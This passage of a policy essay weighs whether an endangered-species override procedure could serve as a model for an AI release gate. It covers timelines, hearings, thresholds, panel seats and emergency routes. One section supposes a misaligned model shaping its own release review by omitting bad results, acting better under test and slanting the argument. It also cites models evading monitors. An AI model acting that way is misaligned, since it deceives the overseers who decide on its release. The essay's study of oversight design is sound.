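The committee's ordinary procedure can take 280 days after consultation ends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at which models had led its index of general capabilities since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that followed it through June 2026 led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days. At that rate, the leading model would change five or six times in 280 days.

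AI models would also improve considerably during the 280 days the full procedure would take. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would be nearly 11 points in 280 days. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 9 points higher than GPT-5, released in August 2025. The procedure's length, just over nine months, would exceed the average time by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. Epoch AI puts that average at seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

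A developer could cite these figures to argue that a slow override is useless. By the time it won, its model might be obsolete and its foreign competitors might have caught up. The evidence could also be out of date, because a developer may update a model several times during a hearing, whereas the trees in Oregon hardly changed while the committee considered them. The panel would then have to decide whether its ruling covered the new version.

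However, the figures show less than they seem to. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even though some increases are within the margin of error. The index also measures general capability, so it doesn't show how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Losing first place for a few months is mainly a problem for the developer, and the public might benefit from the delay if the model had failed its safety conditions.

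The procedure could also be shorter and keep some of its value. The 280 days include 90 for preparing the application, which a well-organized developer wouldn't need because it would already have test results. The Tellico staff had to commission or collect much of their evidence. Someone would still have to check the developer's results, though. June's executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other partners, and it is uncertain whether opponents could prepare a serious challenge in that time.

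Speed is still the difference most likely to make the committee a poor template for AI. If the ordinary exemption route takes longer than an AI model stays competitive, developers will treat the gate as an absolute ban and look for another way around it. For decades, the Defense Department rejected the committee's procedure as too cumbersome, and when the administration finally wanted an exemption, it used the route that took 15 days.

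### Can anyone hear the evidence in public?

Public hearings worked for the spotted owl because making the evidence public did not help anyone cause harm. A detailed account of how an AI model carried out a cyberattack might help people repeat it. So might evidence about how testers got past a model's safeguards, and some of that evidence would also reveal trade secrets.

The June order already tells the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Just Security explains that these agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes subject to the voluntary review. If a panel relied on such tests, the public might learn that a model had crossed the threshold without being able to judge whether the threshold made sense.

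Much of the argument could still take place in public. OpenAI published the share of forbidden cybersecurity requests that its Astra model refused, but did not publish instructions for defeating the refusals. Secretary Hegseth's finding about the Gulf is also public, although it concerns military fuel supplies. A panel could therefore hear the dangerous details in a closed session and publish its conclusions, the main figures and the members' reasons.

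A closed session would deny outsiders the chance to respond. The Ninth Circuit objected to private lobbying in the timber case because the public couldn't respond to arguments it hadn't heard. Letting opponents with security clearances attend would partly solve this problem, but they would have to be real opponents, with enough time and computing power to run their own tests. Otherwise, officials could classify an embarrassing result and nobody in the room would have a reason to object.

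### Is a model evaluation like a jeopardy finding?

Biologists may disagree about how likely a project is to threaten a species, but they know what extinction means. An AI evaluation usually measures how often a model completes a set of tasks. To predict harm from the result, someone also has to estimate who would misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and what else they would need. A low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to use the model.

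How hard it is to set a threshold depends on the danger. Just Security argues that cyber capability provides a testable threshold, but that it is much harder to agree on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even in cybersecurity, legal definitions can be hard to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the incidents that companies had to report still had no settled definition.

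But jeopardy findings are less precise than they may look. Biologists wrongly believed that the snail darter lived in only one stretch of river. Judges and litigants have disagreed about whether the opinion on the Rice's whale was too strict or too weak. The Act could still operate because it gave a particular agency the authority to reach a conclusion with legal consequences. An AI law could give a testing body the same authority. It would take longer to find out how good that body was, because people may stop using a model before anyone knows whether the evaluation was right.

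The committee's method of weighing benefits could be more useful for AI than its method of finding danger. Plater, quoted by des Rosiers, explains that Congress wanted members to compare a project with the alternatives so they didn't have to decide what a species was worth. An AI panel could likewise avoid quantifying the harm of a catastrophe by asking whether releasing a model to everyone was clearly better than releasing it to selected users, removing a dangerous feature, or waiting for better safeguards. OpenAI's partly restricted release of Astra shows that such alternatives are sometimes practical.

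Deciding one case at a time has a deeper problem. Des Rosiers worried that officials could make a strong argument for almost any large project over almost any single species, even though the species might be invaluable as a group. A similar argument applies to AI, because each new model may add only a little to the danger from models people can already use. A panel could approve every release for this reason while the total risk kept growing. Comparing alternatives makes this less likely, since a small additional risk isn't worth taking if a safer release would do. But the panel would also have to consider its earlier approvals, which the Act's four findings don't require.

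### Reversibility

A project that the committee exempts usually threatens a species in one place, and the species may survive elsewhere, as the snail darter did. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can copy them and remove the safeguards.

This makes the Act's mitigation rules a poor fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A dam's owner can keep releasing water for the whooping cranes every year because it still controls the dam. A developer can't do much about how people use copies of a model on their own computers. Any safeguards would have to be in place before release, and the panel's decision would be final once the model was released.

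Releasing a model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to reverse than building a dam, because the developer can limit who uses it, monitor them, and switch it off. Permanent exemptions protect the money invested in a dam, but the case for them is much weaker for hosted models, which developers replace frequently anyway. An override for a hosted model could expire after a set period, or end sooner if new evidence appeared. Ending it would not undo the harm people had already done with the model, or remove the danger that someone would steal the weights.

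Withdrawing a hosted model may limit access to dangerous abilities only temporarily. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, which Epoch's index can't establish, people could often download a similar model within a few months.

Federal policy is currently most permissive where releases are hardest to reverse. In August 2026 the administration told leading AI companies that open-weight models would remain outside the voluntary testing framework. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended this decision, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so applying the same check to both would create paperwork without giving equal protection.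 Checks after release can do little for an open-weight model, which is a good reason to check it more carefully beforehand.

### Who would hold the seats?

Officials who answer to the President hold all but one of the committee's seats, so an AI panel with the same composition could let the White House reward companies it liked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly objects that having the White House vet models before release would give the executive branch immense leverage. It cites China, where a registration requirement for AI services gradually became a licensing system and regulators began to withhold approval on ideological grounds.

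If the gate is strict enough to stop most advanced models, a President who controls the exceptions could get much the same leverage as one who can block releases. Although an override panel can only grant permission, that permission would be extremely valuable because most advanced models could not be released without it.

In the committee's defense, its members haven't always behaved like loyal subordinates. They unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, and in 1992 the head of the EPA voted against an exemption that other parts of the administration supported. The 2026 vote is weak evidence about the members' independence, because the law left them no choice. There is also a democratic argument for using political officials, since whether to accept a risk of disaster is partly a value judgment and voters can't punish independent experts for getting it wrong.

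The stronger case for these seats is that they represented conflicting interests. The Secretary of Agriculture and the head of the EPA might both be loyal to the President and still disagree about a forest. An AI panel could include departments that want powerful models and departments that would have to deal with an attack. The state member is harder to replicate, since a widely released model affects every state. And if the developer, the testers and the panel all depended on the same White House, choosing panel members from different offices wouldn't provide much protection.

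### What if the model helps to make the case?

Unlike a dam being considered for an exemption, an AI model might be able to influence the decision about its own release, particularly if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Developers use AI models for programming and research, so they might ask a model to write the software for its own safety tests or to summarize the results. The model could leave out a worrying result or behave better in a test than it would after release. It could also help draft the argument that a decision was urgent. That argument would be easy to make, because when the median lead over competitors is seven weeks, almost any delay can sound disastrous.

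Models already have some of the abilities this scenario requires. Astra's ability to evade monitors in OpenAI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face show that models can defeat controls, sometimes when nobody has asked them to. Neither shows that a model wanted to be released or tried to deceive the officials deciding on its release, so that part of the scenario is conjecture.

The model might slant the application even without a hidden plan, if training had rewarded it for pleasing its developer and the developer seemed to want a slanted one. Human consultants can have the same bias, and an adversarial hearing is designed to expose it. But the protection would be weaker if the opponents and the judge's staff checked the evidence with the same model or a closely related one, because they might all miss the same error.

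The committee's ban on private advice from employees who worked on the consultation offers a partial solution. A similar rule could let the parties present a model's outputs as evidence but bar the people preparing the panel's report from consulting the model. This would be difficult to enforce because people can hide which tools they used to write a document. Outside testers could also work from original records instead of the developer's summaries.

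The national security route would offer much less protection. In the Gulf case, there was no hearing to test the Secretary of Defense's finding before the vote, and no one corrected even its addition error. A misaligned model that helped write such a document would need to convince only one person that the matter was urgent. A human lobbyist could exploit the same weakness, so it is worth fixing even if no model ever tries to.

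## How would such an override be written for AI, and would it hold in an emergency?

An AI override could copy much of the committee's ordinary exemption process, but it would need a far narrower security clause than section 7(j). A well-written clause could stop officials from using an emergency as an excuse for a general release, though not a President who also had a majority in Congress.

The following example is hypothetical. Cyberattacks have shut down computers at hospitals and water plants, and the President has declared a national emergency. A developer has a new model, Model M, that can repair the flaws the attackers are using faster than any approved model can. But a binding release gate passed by Congress requires a model's safeguards to block 99 percent of forbidden requests, and Model M's block only 92 percent. Anyone who got past the safeguards could use Model M to attack the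 same hospitals. The government wants engineers at 200 hospitals and water plants to have the model, while the developer wants to sell it to everyone.

### A draft of the ordinary route

| Clause | Draft rule for AI | What it copies or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The developer, or a federal agency with the developer's consent | Copies 7(g)(1), without governors; 7(j) mentions no applicant |
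| Threshold tests | An independent testing body confirms that the developer tested the model honestly, looked for a safer release and made no commitment that rules one out | Copies 7(g)(3), but takes the screening away from the panel's chair |
| Findings | No safer release would work; the benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives; release is in the public interest; nobody has made a forbidden commitment; the combined risk from this and earlier overrides is acceptable | Copies 7(h)(1)(A), but replaces regional or national significance with combined risk |
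| Votes | Five of seven members, in person; the President picks the seventh from a list by the opposition's leaders in Congress | Copies 7(h)(1), but replaces the state member in 7(e)(3) |
| Record | A public hearing, closed sessions for dangerous details, and published votes and reasons | Copies 7(g)(4), but corrects 7(g)(8), which opens every record |
| Safeguards | The applicant pays for them, and they must work before anyone gets access | Copies 7(l), with stricter timing |
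| Scope | One version of one model, for named users and uses | Corrects the open-ended "agency action" |
| Expiry | 180 days for a model on the developer's servers; no release of weights | Corrects 7(h)(2), which normally makes exemptions permanent |
| Review | An appeals court hears challenges to any override, filed within 30 days | Copies 7(n), but clearly covers the security route too |

The screening would take 5 days, the hearing and report 30, and the vote 10. The total of 45 days is slightly less than the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically stays ahead. The schedule would leave opponents little time to run their own tests, so they would need access to the model from the first day.

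An AI override could also use some less prominent parts of section 7. The section, as published by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, lets a likely applicant do its own biological assessment, but only in cooperation with the Secretary and under a federal agency's supervision. An AI developer could run the tests itself while the testing body supervised. The committee can also borrow staff from other agencies and subpoena witnesses and documents. An AI panel would need both powers, because few senior officials can judge a safety test.

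In the example, the developer's application for a general release would fail because giving the model only to engineers at the affected sites would be safer and would still help the hospitals. The government's own request would be harder to decide. Officials might be able to run Model M at one secure center and send the repairs out, which would leave fewer people able to misuse it, but the panel would have to judge whether that would be fast enough.

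Even 45 days is too long for a hospital with no working computers, so the law probably needs a security route as well.

### A gate is only as hard to pass as its easiest route

A party that can choose between routes will use the one with the highest value of *p* × *B* − *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the benefit and *C* is the cost, if that value is positive. The figures below are illustrative, although the one-third chance on the ordinary route comes from the committee's record of two exemptions from six applications.

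| Route | *p* | *B* | *C* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 1/3 | 100 | 40 | About −7 |
| Security route like section 7(j) | 1 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Same, with a costlier procedure | 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Same, with narrow scope and early expiry as well | 1 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The strictness of the ordinary route hardly matters when an easy security route is available. Making the security procedure six times as burdensome would still leave it worth 70 to the party, and narrowing the release without adding to the burden would leave it worth 15. The party would use the procedure in either case, so both changes are needed.

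Limiting an override to a brief, narrow release would not necessarily block a real emergency use. If Model M did most of its good in the first few weeks, even that release might be worth 80, compared with 50 from the security route. A developer hoping for years of general sales would gain much less from it. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of restriction because it burdens impostors more than the people it should help.

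The calculation leaves out a lot. The chance of success is a guess from very few cases, and Congress sent two of those to the committee. If only the three cases that the committee decided are counted, *p* rises to two-thirds and the value of the ordinary route rises to about 27. An average also hides the difference between strong and weak applications, which a good procedure should widen.

The formula doesn't include harm to the public, so a positive value doesn't mean a release is wise. It also assumes that whoever chooses the route bears its cost, but an official may spend public money and risk only some embarrassment. And a party that loses on one route can try another. If a special act of Congress offered the full benefit of 100, with a 40 percent chance of success and a cost of 30, it would be worth 10, making it the best choice after Congress had fixed the security route.

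### A security route that buys time

The draft security clause would let the Secretary of Defense and the head of the testing body jointly approve Model M for the 200 sites. The developer would have to consent and keep the model on its own servers. The approval would last 45 days, long enough for the panel to complete the ordinary procedure. Any further use would need the panel's approval, so the clause would only postpone the hearing.

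This follows a principle from Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor who in 2004 designed a system of emergency powers for terrorist attacks. He wanted the executive to act alone only until the legislature could meet and consider the matter. The draft combines that idea with several other restrictions, each of which has drawbacks.

The clause could define an emergency as an attack or disaster that has begun or that intelligence agencies expect within 30 days. It could also require that no approved model be able to handle the event as well as the blocked one. It should say that delay caused by the gate is not an emergency. Secretary Hegseth told the Endangered Species Committee in March 2026, according to CBS News, "We cannot allow our own rules to weaken our standing". An official could make the same argument against any safety rule that a rival country lacks.

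The definition might exclude a real danger that Congress failed to foresee, such as a disease that spreads too slowly to qualify. Officials could also lose hours arguing about whether a threat meets the definition.

A government could get around the standard by interpreting it broadly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private companies to meet the needs of national defense. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists responses to a baby formula shortage and California's energy crisis among the law's uses. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" under administrations of both parties. He writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes such intervention, but the baby formula case supports his claim.

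Even detailed requirements don't help much if the President can waive them. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes a determination that declared oil production, refining and transport capacity essential to national defense, and waived some of the Defense Production Act's requirements to expand that capacity faster. The European Union's AI Act has a related problem because it exempts national security but not public security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out how hard it is to separate the two.

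Ackerman thought a definition could restrain a President only if someone else had to agree that the facts fit it, since a President can always find lawyers to stretch its meaning.

In a crisis, a Roman consul could appoint a dictator but couldn't choose himself. The same reasoning suggests that the department that wants Model M shouldn't be able to approve it alone. The head of the testing body is a sensible second signatory because that person knows why the model failed.

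In a real emergency, this might delay a decision by a few hours, or longer if an official was unreachable, so the law should name a deputy in advance. But the President might dismiss an official who refused and appoint someone more willing. Congress could protect the official from dismissal, but the courts might not uphold this. A dismissal would at least show the public that the government's own expert had objected.

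The draft would limit each finding to one named model. The finding for Model M would list its version number, users and permitted tasks. Without this limit, an AI finding as broad as Hegseth's for the Gulf might cover every model that could help with cybersecurity.

This could slow the response if the attackers changed tactics and the hospitals needed a different model. Requiring a new finding for every software repair would also be absurd, so the clause should allow updates that only strengthen the safeguards. A determined government could sign 20 nearly identical findings in an afternoon, but it would still have to name all 20 models, and a court or journalist could ask why hospitals needed them all.

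With automatic expiry, Model M might switch off during an attack because the panel couldn't meet. The draft could allow one extension of a week if an attack had physically prevented a vote.

An expiry date does little if the officials who granted an approval can also renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents often do. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 22 years later. The Act also required both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but according to Ackerman, neither had done so by 2004.

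Congress once gave itself the power to end an emergency without the President's consent. After the Supreme Court held such powers unconstitutional in 1983, Congress had to replace it with a resolution the President could veto. An AI override should therefore expire unless someone outside the two signatories' offices approves an extension, so that opponents don't need a majority to stop it.

A government might also use the 45 days to make the hospitals dependent on Model M. The hospitals could dismiss contractors, redesign their systems and then argue that switching the model off would be dangerous. This is the same problem as Tellico, so the ban on irreversible commitments should also apply during the emergency, and each site should keep a way of working without the model.

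The signatories should have to write a classified record of the threat, the test results and the alternatives before anyone uses Model M. Judges and selected legislators could read the full version immediately, and the public could see a summary. Writing the record would take an expert a few hours when experts were scarce, and every extra reader would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

Officials could still write a thin or misleading record, and judges usually defer to the executive on security. Legislators from the President's party may not ask difficult questions. Ackerman proposed giving the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to every document and decide how much to tell everyone else. That would work better than leaving disclosure to the officials whose decision was under review, although opposition members might exaggerate a problem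 for political gain.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman's best-known safeguard makes an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. In the short version he wrote for The American Prospect, the President can act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of both houses can then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension needs 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. If the President used the full two weeks, the first 80 percent vote would come after about six and a half months.

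The design is attractive because legislators can support the government during the initial panic without giving it permanent powers. As time passes, a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency, so the President has a reason to use the powers moderately and keep the support of some opponents. Ackerman said he had "no stake" in the exact numbers. South Africa has a simpler version, in which parliament can approve the first few months by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for every later extension.

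The drawback in the example is that if the attacks continued for seven months, just over a fifth of the members of either house could take Model M away from the hospitals, even if it was working well. Some members might do so to embarrass the President or win an unrelated concession.

The schedule also fits AI poorly, because a government could replace Model M with its successor long before the 80 percent vote and claim that the new model needed only a simple majority. Ackerman anticipated a similar trick with repeated emergencies, so he proposed that the required majority fall gradually after an emergency ended, at the same rate as it had risen. For AI, the required majority should be tied to the emergency and the use, so that replacing the model wouldn't reset it.

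Ackerman was designing a limit on detention without trial. He justified requiring more than a simple majority on the ground that the Constitution allows such detention only in exceptional circumstances, although he had opposed a 60 percent rule for tax increases. Regulating AI releases looks more like ordinary legislation, so his argument gives weaker support to a similar rule for them.

Instead of relying on Congress for extensions, the panel could require more of its own votes each time, perhaps five for the first extension, six for the second and all seven for any after that. This would avoid restricting future legislators and would be much quicker. But one stubborn member could eventually end a useful deployment, and a President could try to replace that member. Stopping at six votes would be safer because it would still require broad agreement without giving any single member a veto.

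### Going around the gate

These restrictions don't matter if another law lets the government do the same thing. In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

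It is unclear whether the threat would have worked in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) excerpts an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. He distinguished a government demand for Claude without the contract's limits on its use from a demand that Anthropic retrain the model without its safety restrictions. He considered the second more extreme, but thought the first was legally contested too.

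According to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, the government then turned to a procurement law and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused. The dispute was about military use rather than a release gate, but it shows how quickly officials can move from one statute to another.

In June, US officials used another kind of law, export controls. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they had ordered the company to limit foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. That order restricted access rather than expanding it, but a government that can block a developer's sales could offer to lift the restriction if the developer agreed to an emergency deployment, so the consent required by the draft might mean little.

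President Trump has said that existing laws let the government deal with dangerous AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested those laws on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The Defense Production Act was also due to expire in December 2026, but Congress has extended it many times.

The draft should therefore say that no other law can authorize or compel the release of a model that failed the gate unless that law specifically mentions the gate. This would give a developer a good defense against an order under the Defense Production Act. It would also prevent an official with a general waiver power, like the one for border barriers, from waiving the gate without Congress noticing.

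The procedure wouldn't bind Congress, which could exempt Model M by name or repeal the procedure entirely. Ackerman accepted that a later majority could repeal his system, but thought legislators would hesitate to attack the framework itself because that would start a much larger public argument. The Tellico rider is a reason to doubt that they would hesitate.

In the hypothetical emergency, the government could get Model M to the hospitals within a day or two. If it later wanted a general release, it would have to persuade the panel or pass a law. Hospitals that had found the model useful might lobby for that law, and the developer certainly would. Opponents could cite the panel's published reasons in the debate, but they would still need enough votes to defeat the bill.
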